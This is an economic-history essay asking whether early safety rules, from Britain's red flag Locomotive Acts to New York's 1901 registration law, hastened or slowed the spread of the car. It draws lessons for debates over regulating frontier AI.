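# Did Safety Rules Speed Up or Slow Down the Spread of the Car, and What Does That Mean for AI?

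## Two stories about cars and rules, and how to test them

Motor vehicles spread through the United States within about two generations. Americans had some 8,000 of them in 1900 and more than 26 million in 1930. Throughout, governments introduced rules, including speed limits, number plates, driving licences, traffic codes, compulsory insurance and, from the 1960s, federal standards for how manufacturers had to build cars. Whether those rules helped or hindered the car's spread is a question of economic history that now matters to the debate about artificial intelligence, because supporters and opponents of AI regulation both cite the car as a precedent. They disagree mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the debate still uses terms from driving. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Michael Parekh, December 2026) discusses a proposal by Dario Amodei,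 who runs the AI company Anthropic, for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI.

### The brakes and the red flag

In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science adviser, spoke to a business conference in Utah. Critics were warning that regulation would make American firms lose their race with China. According to Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023), she answered that regulation is like brakes on a car. She said good rules let "you go faster, once you know that you're in control," and that AI would not deliver its full power until people trusted it.

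Those are two separate claims. Brakes help a driver, who can go faster because he can stop, while trust makes other people willing to buy the product or tolerate it. Most versions of the argument rest on trust. Lynne Parker, another White House AI official, had already told Fortune (2021) that without trust in these technologies nobody will be able to use them, and that "the right regulation can actually spur innovation." *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes with approval Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Commission's AI Office: "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation."

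Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a 2026 essay by the programmer Greg Wilson, makes a related case from seat belts. Wilson writes that carmakers called each safety requirement premature and predicted that it would raise costs and kill innovation, but that deaths fell after each one and the industry survived. This is a more modest claim than Prabhakar's, because an industry can survive a rule that drives away some customers. Even if Wilson is right on every point, it doesn't follow that seat belts increased car sales.

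The opposing story begins with a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Bronwyn Howell told it in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. She wrote that both Europe and the United States had such rules, and that they delayed the gains from faster travel while giving the public a false sense of security. In AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), she named Britain and Vermont, whose 1894 law lasted two years. She argued that the flag laws withheld the benefit of speed and guarded against a danger that came more from horses, which bolt, than from engines. She also argued that they kept pedestrians from learning how to behave around fast vehicles, so that many more people were harmed once the laws ended.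 This last claim is about British casualties after 1896, and Howell gives no figures for it.

Human Progress' *Don't Slam the Brakes on Technological Progress*, which first appeared in The Times in September 2025, gives the bluntest version of the story that rules slowed the car. It concedes that the 1865 Act may have spared a few pedestrians, but argues that "it certainly stunted any early car industry" and that the horse-carriage and rail lobbies backed the law for their own protection. The lobbies' motive doesn't establish the law's effect, because lobbyists sometimes back laws that turn out to do very little. "Certainly" is also a strong word when nobody has measured how large the industry would have been without the law.

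Both stories could be true of the rules they describe. A law that holds every vehicle to walking pace and a law that requires seat belts have little in common except that both are about safety, so neither side can generalise from its favourite rule to regulation as a whole.

### What each story has to assume

Stated in full, the trust version of the brakes story is a chain of four claims:

1. Safety rules reduced the harm that cars did, or at least people's fear of them.
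2. Less fear brought in more buyers, or made everybody else readier to put up with cars.
3. This effect was large beside the effects of price, income and roads.
4. The same would hold for AI.

The opening claim is easier to check for harm than for fear. If a rule reduced harm, deaths per mile should have fallen sooner in places that adopted it than in similar places that did not. But a driver who feels safer may drive less carefully, which is called risk compensation. The share of a measure's expected benefit lost this way is its offset. If engineers expect a device to prevent 100 deaths and it prevents 60, the offset is 40 percent, and an offset of 100 percent means the device prevented no deaths overall. Fear of the early car has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as local bans, hostile by-laws and votes, because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s.

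Fear could have limited car ownership in two ways, because both buyers and bystanders were afraid. Buyer trust is a purchaser's confidence that the product will not harm them. Public toleration is the willingness of people who do not use a technology to let others use it around them. A pedestrian hit by a car suffers what economists call external harm, which is harm to someone who neither bought nor sold the product, and buyer trust does not make up for it. Higher sales of safer models at the same price would be evidence for buyer trust. If a town or parliament lifted its restrictions after drivers were required to have licences or insurance, that would be evidence for public toleration.

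Wilson's essay, one of the better-known arguments for regulation, contains evidence on buyer trust that counts against the brakes story. Wilson writes that people comparing cars look mostly at price, fuel economy and styling and do not systematically seek out crash-test ratings. This supports the essay's argument that the market won't deliver safety unaided, but buyers who ignore safety when they choose a car are unlikely to have stayed away from cars for lack of it. Wilson also says that once a rule is in force, manufacturers discover that safety features are selling points. That is hard to reconcile with buyers ignoring safety, and Wilson cites no sales records, which could settle the question.

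A safety rule could easily have helped the car spread a little and still explain little of mass ownership. Anyone who claims that safety rules let the car spread has to show that the rules had a substantial effect compared with cheaper cars, higher wages and better roads. If ownership grew at the same pace with and without the rule, the claim would fail even if the rule saved many lives.

The evidence on AI so far is about trust, and it is mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) draws on a statistical model from the consultancy KPMG in which confidence in the governance of AI is the strongest driver of trust in it, with a coefficient of 0.62, against 0.11 for knowledge and training. This supports Sioli's view. But concern about risks has little effect on trust in the same model (a coefficient of −0.08), so governance may not build trust by calming people's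 fears. The paper also cites an older finding that usefulness predicts adoption of a technology better than ease of use does, and concludes that use can rise without a matching rise in trust.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) takes the other side. It calls trust a robust antecedent of AI adoption, citing studies of chatbots that give advice, emotional support and counselling. Its own survey covers only people who already use the systems, so it leaves out anyone kept away by distrust. It also measures trust and use at a single moment, so it can't easily separate trust that leads to use from trust that grows out of use. The claim may well be right for chatbots that people turn to for emotional support but wrong for ones that fix spreadsheets.

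The red flag story also rests on the assumptions that the law restricted vehicle use in practice, that there was a vehicle worth buying for it to hold back, and that Britain lagged because of the law. The story applies to AI only if AI rules resemble a walking-pace speed limit. Comparisons of Britain with its neighbours, and of Britain before and after the 1896 repeal, can help test the historical assumptions but not the comparison with AI rules.

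### Counting cars

Adoption means how many people own or use a technology. For cars the usual measure is motor vehicles registered per 1,000 people. In the raw totals, the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) puts the United States at 8,000 vehicles in 1900, 468,500 in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920. The US Department of Energy gives the figure per 1,000 people for each year, which by decade comes to this:

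| Year | Vehicles per 1,000 people | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.11 | |
| 1910 | 5.07 | 5 |
| 1920 | 86.8 | 82 |
| 1930 | 217.3 | 131 |
| 1940 | 245.6 | 28 |
| 1950 | 323.7 | 78 |
| 1960 | 410.4 | 87 |
| 1970 | 545.4 | 135 |
| 1980 | 710.7 | 165 |
| 1990 | 773.4 | 63 |
| 2000 | 800.3 | 27 |
| 2010 | 808.4 | 8 |

By 2024, the country had 298 million registered vehicles, including motorcycles, or about 88 for every 100 residents, according to the highway agency's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026).

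The early figures are less reliable than they look. New York became the first state to require registration in April 1901, so the figure of 8,000 vehicles for 1900 cannot be a count of registrations, and a footnote to the official series says it includes "numerous estimates." Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type*, the standard scholarly compilation, gives the same totals, but it appears to repeat the official series rather than provide a second count. An error of a few thousand vehicles would not change the shape of the curve, but it would matter a good deal in a comparison of two states in 1903.

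Registration is also a legal act, so laws can change how many vehicles are registered in a state without changing how many are driven there. Montana had 2.18 registered vehicles per resident in 2024, about five times Delaware's 0.43, but Montana has no sales tax, and owners who live elsewhere register vehicles there to avoid paying one. Registration counts don't measure how much people drive, either. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of registered vehicles stayed at 276 million while the average distance each one was driven fell from 11,797 miles to 10,523.

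Car ownership grew so fast in the early years that a rule's effect would show up in national totals only if it were very large, the kind both stories assume. From 1910 to 1920, ownership per person rose about 33 percent a year. At that pace, a rule that cut ownership by a tenth would have set the country back by roughly four months, which is well within the error of the estimates.

### The world without the rule

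A claim that a rule sped up or slowed down the spread of the car compares what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and the obvious methods are unreliable.

The simplest test compares the years before a rule with the years after it. In 1966, Congress passed the US Safety Act, which introduced federal standards for new vehicles. American ownership rose by 102 vehicles per 1,000 people in the ten years before the Act and by 170 in the ten years after. Those numbers fit the brakes story, but the comparison attributes the whole difference to the Act. The large generation born after the Second World War was reaching driving age over the same years and would have wanted cars whatever Congress did.

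Comparing places with many rules to places with few runs into reverse causation, because cars also lead to rules. FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, lists 4 cars in 1895, 800 in 1898 and 8,000 in 1900, all before the first state registration law, which affected fewer than 1,000 vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997) shows that states adopted registration at different dates. If the states with the most cars tended to legislate first, states with rules will have more cars, and the rules will seem to have caused the difference. The comparison can also make rules seem to slow adoption when they didn't. People who dislike cars will both restrict them and buy few, so the restriction will seem to have caused low sales that were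 due to the dislike.

The best remedy is a natural experiment, which compares otherwise similar places that got a rule at different times or never got it. Its value depends on why the timing differed. The comparison is informative if one state acted early because its legislature happened to be sitting that year, but not if it acted early because its roads were already full, since the spread of cars would then have led to the rule.

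In Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025), Ron De Jesus, a corporate privacy officer, says that privacy laws in Illinois, California and the European Union reassured the public and so increased adoption of smart home assistants and wearable health devices. That may be true, but De Jesus gives no adoption figures and doesn't compare these places with those that had no such law, where people were also buying smart speakers.

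### How a rule could change ownership

A rule could change how many people own cars by affecting buyer trust or public toleration. It could also do so by coordinating drivers, which doesn't depend on trust. When everybody keeps to the same side and follows the same signals, driving is quicker and a car is worth more to its owner. This benefit depends on uniformity, which is why these debates keep returning to pre-emption, where a higher government's law overrides or forbids differing local laws. Parker's complaint in 2021 was partly that a patchwork of approaches does nothing for innovation.

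Legal permission to operate has a more direct effect. A law can ban a machine or restrict it until it is useless, and a later law can make its use clearly legal where that was in doubt. The same legislature may do both within a few years, so a "safety law" can be the one that allowed the machine to be used.

Rules also create compliance costs, the money a maker or user spends to obey them. If these costs raise the price of a car, fewer people buy one. A cost that is the same for every firm is a heavier burden on small firms, which gives large firms an advantage and may leave buyers with fewer makers and higher prices. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that compares the flag laws with California's Senate Bill 1047, reports this burden on small firms as a leading criticism of the bill, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest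 AI models. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which makes the threat to start-ups less direct than critics implied. The governor vetoed it in 2024, so there is no outcome to check.

Which channel matters most depends heavily on what the rule governs. User rules apply to drivers and driving, while product standards apply to how the vehicle must be built or perform. The 1968 American requirement that new cars have seat belts was a product standard, and the law that the Australian state of Victoria passed in 1970 requiring people to wear them was a user rule. A product standard puts the burden on the maker and applies only to new vehicles, whereas a user rule puts it on the driver and, if enforced, can cover every vehicle on the road from the day it takes effect.

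*Boiler Wrecks* uses steamboats to show what happens when lawmakers write mostly one kind of rule. After a series of boiler explosions and fires, Congress in 1852 specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. It did not ban racing, and crews with approved boilers kept doing it. Rival boats raced to win passengers, and according to the note, many were wrecked that way.

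## Britain's Locomotive Acts and the man with the red flag, 1861 to 1896

Britain's Locomotive Acts, which governed engines on public roads from 1861, combined user rules on speed and crew size with product standards for an engine's weight, width and wheels. Parliament wrote them for traction engines, the heavy steam machines that hauled waggons and travelled between farms to plough and thresh. Petrol cars arrived more than two decades later and fell under the same rules. By then English law no longer required the red flag but still limited engines to walking pace.

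| Act | Speed limit | Minimum crew | Person on foot ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph, 5 mph in towns | 2 | None |
| 1865 | 4 mph, 2 mph in towns | 3 | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 (England) | 4 mph, 2 mph in towns | 3 | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| 1896 (vehicles under 3 tons) | 14 mph, cut by regulation to 12 mph or less | No minimum | None |

### Engines that could travel only at night

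By 1860, according to T. R. Nicholson's history *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982), the steam coaches of the 1830s were long gone and most steam vehicles on the roads were agricultural. Their makers and owners wanted a settled right to drive them on the highway, with agreed tolls. The *Locomotive Act 1861* gave them one, but required at least two people to drive an engine, and another to take charge of the waggons if it pulled more than two.

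The 1861 Act set speed limits that were generous for machines of that size, but its more important provision let the Home Secretary restrict engines wherever they caused danger or inconvenience. Residents complained, magistrates backed them, and the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, confined engines in several districts to the night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. Grey told MPs that he had never forbidden engines outright and that the residents were very satisfied. Farmers were dissatisfied. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two traction engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the machines up if such an order applied to him, partly because it was hard to get an engine into a field in the dark. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Earl of Hardwicke told the Lords that these orders had almost put a stop to "a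 valuable mode of traction."

When Hardwicke introduced the bill that became the red flag law, he presented it as the remedy. Three MPs had brought it into the Commons in March 1865, and Hansard lists it as a bill for regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes." It replaced the Home Secretary's power with fixed national rules, though town authorities would have some control over engines in their own streets. An engine could travel by day, at no more than 4 mph, with a third crew member walking ahead to warn riders. It could weigh up to 14 tons and measure up to nine feet across, though some lanes were only twelve feet wide.

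Much of the Commons debate on 26 April 1865 was about the man who would walk ahead of the engine. Some members wanted him a hundred yards ahead, others wanted him right in front, and one thought that without a rule he would spend the journey talking to the driver. According to Hansard, MPs voted by 90 to 32 for a distance of "not more" than sixty yards, and by 73 to 35 against raising it to a hundred. The evidence on danger was anecdotal. Grey said there had been fatal accidents, but Wykeham Martin said engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without one. Acton Ayrton argued that slow engines would obstruct traffic more, and that in London 10 mph might be better than 2.

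The bill that reached the Lords seems not to have required a flag. The Earl of Carnarvon, who thought the bill dangerous, described a man who would signal with his hand and could legally walk as little as five or ten yards in front of the locomotive. The final Act required him to walk at least sixty yards ahead and carry a red flag, so both requirements were probably added after that debate, as concessions to peers who thought the bill too lax.

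The 1865 Act therefore loosened the law for some vehicles and tightened it for others. For a farmer's engine restricted to night travel by an order, 4 mph by day was an improvement on 10 mph in the dark. This modestly supports the brakes story, since Parliament allowed the machines out in daylight only on terms meant to reassure other road users. For a light steam carriage, whose appeal was speed, the Act was close to a ban.

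### Did the railways write the law?

Many sources, including Human Progress, say that railway and horse-carriage interests were behind the 1865 Act. *The growth of motor traffic*, a chapter of the Buchanan Report (1963), an official British study of traffic in towns, says that Parliament originally passed the Locomotive Acts to protect railways from steam coaches. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note, blames powerful lobbying interests. The evidence for these claims is thin. The Buchanan Report offers none, and the law review note relies on a 2015 newspaper feature.

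The story may come from real events that happened earlier. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Motor Vehicles* (1911) describes how steam coaches ran regular services from the 1820s, including one between Cheltenham and Gloucester at average speeds of 10 to 14 mph, until horse-haulage interests obstructed them with prohibitive tolls and hostile laws. The railways took the traffic. This happened a generation before 1865, by which time hardly any steam coaches were left to suppress.

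The 1865 debates were a quarrel among landowners. The bill's supporters spoke for farmers who wanted steam ploughs, and its opponents worried about horses, narrow lanes and the cost of road repairs. One opponent, Mr Greenwood, asked the Commons to reject it at third reading because, in Hansard's summary, it would let engines "travel over every kind of road without restriction." In June, Kinnaird complained that opponents had chosen the Lords select committee in order to defeat the bill, but Carnarvon denied this. Kinnaird also told the House, according to Hansard, that one peer had threatened to take the farm of any tenant who used an engine near a road.

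Railway companies may have influenced the Act through private lobbying, which speeches wouldn't show. But the bill removed the power behind the night-time orders, which a railway trying to end steam traffic on the roads in 1865 would have had good reason to keep. Without a document from the period, the lobbying claim is a guess.

### The flag goes and the speed limit stays

Parliament had doubts about the flag within six years of requiring it. In 1871 the Earl of Dunmore called the flagman "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that would otherwise have passed quietly. According to Hansard, his bill would have abolished the flag and raised the speed limits to 8 mph in the country and 4 mph in towns. Dunmore said that steam omnibuses had run successfully in Paris the year before at 10 mph, and that Edinburgh had also tried them. He also said that a coal owner had lost a contract for 30,000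 tons for lack of steam haulage. The bill went to a select committee and did not become law.

By 1877 a parliamentary committee had heard evidence, mentioned in Hansard, that the flag frightened horses to a considerable extent. The next year the minister in charge, George Sclater-Booth, told MPs that they all agreed on abolishing it because it "did more harm than good." The flag itself, as distinct from the walker, was therefore probably a bad safety measure even for the engines it was meant for. Colonel Beaumont wanted to drop the third man too, and said that on country roads where everyone knew the engines, employing him was "little more than a solemn farce." He failed, and Parliament replaced the flagman, in England only, with a person walking at least twenty yards ahead to help with horses when needed.

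Sclater-Booth also resisted letting each county set its own terms. Hansard reports him saying it would be "intolerable" if an engine met different rules and penalties each time it passed from one county to another. This is the argument for pre-emption. He only partly succeeded, because the 1878 Act let counties pass byelaws on the use of engines and charge up to £10 a year for a licence. Nicholson found that some counties exceeded their powers and kept the flag requirement, and that West Sussex demanded a second flagman behind the engine.

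Until 1881 the Acts had mostly governed the machines Parliament had in mind. That year the court of Queen's Bench ruled that they covered every self-propelled vehicle, even a steam tricycle. Britannica says that the heavy traction engine went on developing and that "light motor vehicles were little more heard of in Great Britain."

### The repeal of 1896

The campaign for repeal began in earnest when French and German cars reached Britain in the 1890s. Sir David Salomons, mayor of Tunbridge Wells, organised a motor vehicle exhibition in October 1895 and advised officials on a new law. Harry Lawson, a company promoter, bought up patent rights and floated motor companies before the law had changed, so at least some investors expected repeal. A Liberal bill lapsed when the government fell in 1895, and the Conservatives took it up.

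Enforcement in these years was erratic. Evelyn Ellis drove a French-built car from Southampton to Malvern in July 1895 without interference, then drove around England trying to get prosecuted, but never was. John Henry Knight, however, was fined in Farnham that October. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold's imported Benz pass his cottage at about 8 mph and chased it. The fines and costs came to more than £4, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014). The constable complained that nobody was walking in front of the car, but he didn't mention a flag.

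The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles from the earlier Locomotive Acts if they weighed less than three tons unladen and gave off no visible smoke or vapour. They had to carry a lamp and a bell, and the law otherwise treated them as carriages. The Act capped their speed at 14 mph and let the Local Government Board, a central department, set a lower limit. The Board's limits depended on weight, and Grace's Guide's *1896 Locomotives on Highways Act* gives them as 12 mph for vehicles up to a ton and a half, 8 mph up to two tons and 5 mph above that. Heavier engines stayed under the old Acts, and in 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still explained the 1865 penalties to their operators.

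Lawson celebrated the day the Act came into force, 14 November 1896, with a drive from London to Brighton that became known as the Emancipation Run. Of the 58 entries, 33 started and 13 arrived. Parliament had dropped the red flag rule eighteen years earlier, but Motor Sport points out that many historians still say the run marked the end of the rule, and *Boiler Wrecks* makes the same mistake.

### What the law could have cost in steam and petrol

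*Boiler Wrecks* reports the view that a three-decade delay lost Britain its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States. In a footnote, it says that proving this is beyond its scope and that its argument depends only on people having believed it. One of the footnote's three sources is the Commons debate of April 1865, some twenty years before the first petrol car, so it can't show what the Act did to the car industry.

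The claim combines two kinds of loss. Britain may have adopted cars more slowly, or it may have lost an industrial lead as foreign firms took business that British firms could have had. The second can happen without the first, because people can buy imported cars.

The figure of three decades fits only steam carriages. Britannica names four builders of light steam vehicles between 1860 and 1862, five between 1866 and 1878, and none in the years after the court ruling of 1881. The list covers only notable examples, but the pattern is what one would expect if the law discouraged such vehicles. Usable steam vehicles already existed. The Earl of Caithness told the Lords in 1865 that he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groat's without frightening a single horse.

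Without the Acts, steam omnibuses and road haulage could well have grown in the 1870s, since both had paying customers and could afford a trained crew. It is less clear that private owners would have taken up steam cars. Britannica says that even by 1910 these appealed mainly to men who were or had been steam engineers, whereas Daimler's petrol engine suited anyone of average mechanical ability. The minister who introduced the 1896 bill said that British motorists faced impediments that did not exist elsewhere, yet the French car industry still began with petrol, when the engineer Émile Levassor took up Daimler's engine in 1887. It seems likely that the Acts kept some steam buses and waggons off British roads, but unlikely that they prevented early mass motoring.

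The law could restrict petrol cars for only about ten years, since Gottlieb Daimler's engine dates from 1885 and Karl Benz's car from 1886. In England, Edward Butler built a petrol tricycle in 1885, but the 1881 ruling meant that nobody could legally drive one faster than walking pace. French firms spent the next nine years on expensive experiments, but Britannica describes French progress as slow until 1894, when the newspaper *Petit Journal* organised a trial run from Paris to Rouen. The winner of the following year's race from Paris to Bordeaux and back averaged 15 mph over 744 miles.

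Very few people owned cars anywhere while the Acts were in force. The United States had only a handful of cars in 1895, and France, which led Europe in motoring, had only 1,672 motor vehicles in use in 1899, three years after the British repeal. If Britain would have had that many in 1896 without the Acts, which is a generous assumption, the Acts had by then kept about 1,700 vehicles off the road in a population of around 40 million. Any serious loss of adoption would have to have come after the repeal, because British mechanics, dealers and buyers started late and took years to catch up.

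### How fast Britain caught up

British car ownership after 1896 is a test of that possibility, though the figures need care. Britannica gives 154,415 motor vehicles registered in the United Kingdom by 30 September 1908, including 65,026 motorcycles. The other 89,389 were 71,405 private cars, 12,104 trade vehicles and 5,880 public service vehicles. Those 89,389 vehicles come to about 2.0 per 1,000 people, against 2.24 in the United States that year.

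Going by registrations, Britain had almost caught up with America twelve years after repeal, but the British number is probably too high. It counts every vehicle registered since the start of 1904, when registration under the Motor Car Act 1903 began, except those whose registration had been cancelled. Owners who scrapped a car or sold it abroad did not always cancel, and some cars were registered twice with different authorities. The tax authorities issued licences for only 48,019 private cars in 1908, a third fewer than the number registered. They also licensed 17,300 motor vehicles for hire, which brings the total without motorcycles to 65,319. This total may be too low, since it has no separate entry for trade vehicles, and Britannica says that many unlicensed cars were still driven on special occasions such as elections.

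Grace's Guide's *1907 Statistics of Vehicles* lists 61,617 pleasure cars, 4,124 heavy vehicles and 53,877 motorcycles in June 1907, a total of 119,618. This agrees well with Britannica, where registrations of all kinds rose from 74,038 in September 1905 to 154,415 three years later. A straight line between those two figures gives about 121,000 for June 1907. The 1907 figure is lower than the other two estimates mainly because it is earlier, and it has the same problem with scrapped cars. Its breakdown by nation is unusable because the entries add up to only about a third of the pleasure-car total.

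| Count, without motorcycles | Vehicles | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| UK, registered, June 1907 | 65,741 | 1.5 |
| UK, licensed, 1908 | 65,319 | 1.5 |
| UK, registered, September 1908 | 89,389 | 2.0 |
| UK, registered, September 1909 | 108,773 | 2.4 |
| France, in use, 1908 | 37,586 | 1.0 |

In 1908 Britain seems to have had between two thirds and nine tenths as many motor vehicles per head as the United States. It is more certain that Britain was ahead of France. The French figures come from tax schedules, so they are best compared with British licence figures. On that basis, Britain had 48,019 private cars and France had 22,252, which gave Britain nearly twice as many per head.

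*The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025), an economic history of why America adopted the car so quickly, compares motor vehicles per head across twelve countries. In 1913 the United Kingdom still led the European countries in the comparison, with 36 percent of the American level, while the others all had less than 15 percent. Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures* gives a figure of about 228,000 cars in use in the United Kingdom, or 5 per 1,000 people. By 1929 Britain had fallen to 14 percent of the American level, but Eli and colleagues attribute part of the American lead to the cheap Model T, and Britain's decline came long after the red flag rule had ended.

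These figures make it unlikely that the Acts severely held back British motoring for a generation, but they are consistent with a smaller effect. Britain was richer per head than France or Germany, so it might have been further ahead of them without the Acts. British registrations, excluding motorcycles, rose by about a fifth between September 1908 and September 1909, so if British motoring had been one year further along, there would have been about a fifth more vehicles in 1908. The comparison with France and Germany could therefore miss a lag of a year or two. The Buchanan Report's claim that the Acts kept the car from taking root "for a few years" is about the strongest the figures can support.

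### The lost industrial lead

The case for industrial damage is better. In 1907 Britain imported motor vehicles and parts worth £4.17 million and exported £1.38 million worth, and its factories finished 11,700 cars and chassis. Six years later its output was still behind that of France, which had far fewer cars per head:

| Country | Motor vehicles made in 1913 |
|---|---|
| United States | about 400,000 |
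| France | 45,000 |
| United Kingdom | 34,000 |
| Germany | 23,000 |

Even the British total overstates what British industry made, because the country's largest producer was Ford, which assembled 6,139 cars from kits shipped from America. Wolseley came next with 3,000. British buyers overtook French buyers well before British makers overtook French makers. A late start is a natural explanation, since French firms had been building and selling petrol cars for years before a British firm could legally drive one at a useful speed.

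But the two countries differed in more than the Locomotive Acts. Britannica describes racing as vitally important to the car's development up to 1904, and British authorities had no power to close roads for races in England or Scotland, even after the Acts ended. Germany had Daimler and Benz and no red flag law, yet it made fewer vehicles than Britain in 1913, so an early start evidently didn't guarantee a large industry.

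Starting late also had advantages. Britannica says that British makers learned from French mistakes at comparatively small cost, and it credits them with the multiple-disk clutch, the detachable wheel and the six-cylinder engine. In 1902, less than six years after the repeal, a British Napier won the Gordon Bennett Cup, an international race for cars built entirely in the countries they represented. According to Grace's Guide, Britain exported 7,500 cars in 1913 and imported 6,600. Other figures on the same page, for a year ending in March, put the value of imports at nearly twice that of exports, perhaps because they include parts. Britain had never led in petrol cars, so the Acts probably deprived its industry of several years of practice rather than a lead, while the French were getting a great deal of practice.

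This history better supports a narrower lesson for AI than the one in *Boiler Wrecks*, which warns that regulators who clamp down too hard and too early may do more damage than the technology would have done. Much of the 1865 Act was a tolerable trade-off for the 14-ton engines it was written for. It did most of its harm after the definition of a locomotive came to include light vehicles that hardly existed when Parliament wrote it. The note also observes that the Act treated a fourteen-ton traction engine and a one-ton car alike. An AI rule would have a similar flaw if its definition, drafted for the riskiest systems of its day, later covered much less dangerous ones. Parliament took fifteen years after the 1881 ruling to change the definition, and it acted only when imported cars had given British motorists something to campaign for.

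## Number plates, licences and speed limits, 1901 to 1914

Parliament's 1896 Act exempted cars from a law written for traction engines. Over the next fifteen years, legislators in Britain and the United States wrote the first rules for cars. Most were user rules, which required owners to put number plates on their vehicles, drivers to carry a licence and everyone to keep below a set speed. These rules cost little to obey, and motorists had asked for several of them.

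### New York's bargain of 1901

Governor Benjamin Odell of New York signed the first state registration law on 25 April 1901. According to *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry, 2016), owners had to register with the state and display their initials on the back of the vehicle in letters at least three inches high. The state supplied no plates, so some owners fixed metal house letters to leather or wood and others painted the letters on the car. Too many motorists shared initials, so in May 1903 the legislature had the Secretary of State give each owner a number instead.

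The law covered few people at first. Owners had filed 715 applications by September 1901 and 1,566 by the following April. A newspaper dispatch from Albany, reprinted in *New York State Registers Automobiles, Sets Speed Limits* (2013), estimated that the 1903 law affected over 2,500 motorists.

The New York Tribune reported in 1901 that motorists were "rejoicing" at the new state law, even though it required them to label their cars. They welcomed it because it also limited local rules. Until then each town had made its own, and some towns treated cars worse than horses. The new law stopped local authorities from banning cars, even on roads they controlled, and from setting speed limits below 8 mph in cities or 15 mph in the country. The Tribune later wrote that one aim was to stop towns "harassing" owners with local regulations.

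The same law therefore made car owners traceable and made cars legal on every road in the state. To motorists, this pre-emption of local bans was surely worth more than the nuisance of putting letters on their cars. The lowest speed limit that local authorities could set on rural roads was generous too. In *The Car Culture*, the historian James Flink describes a tester from the Olds factory who drove 820 miles from Detroit to New York that autumn, on very muddy roads, at an average of 14 mph.

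Number plates gave the police a way to trace drivers. In 1904 Justice Laughlin, ruling for a New York appeal court, wrote that plates would deter drivers from breaking the law, help to enforce the speed limits and make it possible to hold drivers responsible for accidents. A lower court had thrown out the registration law as class legislation because it exempted cars that dealers held in stock. The appeal judges restored the law by interpreting it to cover any car that a dealer drove on a public road.

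Bystanders gained less than Laughlin hoped. In *The Law of Automobiles* (1909), the New York lawyer Xenophon Huddy reported that owners lent and exchanged plates, and that registering cars had done little to catch the driver who sped away "leaving nothing behind but his victim." A plate also identified only the owner, and by 1909 the courts had settled that an owner did not have to pay for harm done by someone who had borrowed the car, or by a chauffeur driving it for his own purposes. Pennsylvania instead registered drivers, each of whom hung his own number on whatever car he was driving. Huddy thought this a more direct way to identify offenders. Neither system ensured that a driver could pay his victim, a problem legislators later tried to solve with compulsory insurance.

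### Towns, states and Congress

New York went further in 1904 with a Motor Vehicle Law that, Huddy explains, voided the local ordinances and let a town set its own speed limit only on three conditions. The town had to apply the same limit to all other vehicles, post the limit on signs, and punish motorists no more heavily than other drivers. Under the first condition, a village that wanted to hold cars to 8 mph had to hold trotting horses to 8 mph as well. A New York court later remarked that motorists had asked for the law because village and city rules were so numerous and conflicting. When Buffalo tried to charge car owners for street repairs, the courts held that the 1904 law had taken away the city's power to do so.

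Motorists could fare much worse where the state had left local powers alone. Marin County, north of San Francisco, barred cars from its highways between sunset and sunrise. A motorist went to jail for breaking the rule, which the California Supreme Court upheld in 1905, partly because country horses were not yet used to cars. The court added that such an ordinance might become unreasonable once they were. The highest court in Massachusetts let towns close particular roads to cars altogether. For some years Missouri required motorists to have a separate licence from every county they drove through. Even a state law did not always protect motorists. Pennsylvania made visitors remove the tags of other states, and its courts let Philadelphia demand a city licence and tag on top of the state's.

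The obvious remedy was a national law. According to Flink, the American Automobile Association and the National Association of Automobile Manufacturers promoted several federal bills from 1905 onwards, but all of them died in committee because legislators doubted that federal regulation was necessary or constitutional. The campaign continued, and the Congressional Record (1908) lists a petition for national regulation from the Yale Automobile Club. A newspaper report of February 1910, *National Laws for Automobiles*, describes a convention called by the American Automobile Association in Washington while a federal registration bill was before a House committee.

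The constitutional doubt was serious. Congress may regulate commerce between the states, but it was not clear that a Sunday drive from New York into New Jersey counted as commerce. Huddy quotes Henry Brown, a retired Supreme Court justice, who thought it "very doubtful" that the power extended to private carriages crossing state lines for pleasure. Huddy suggested that Congress first take charge of the interstate roads and then regulate whatever travelled on them.

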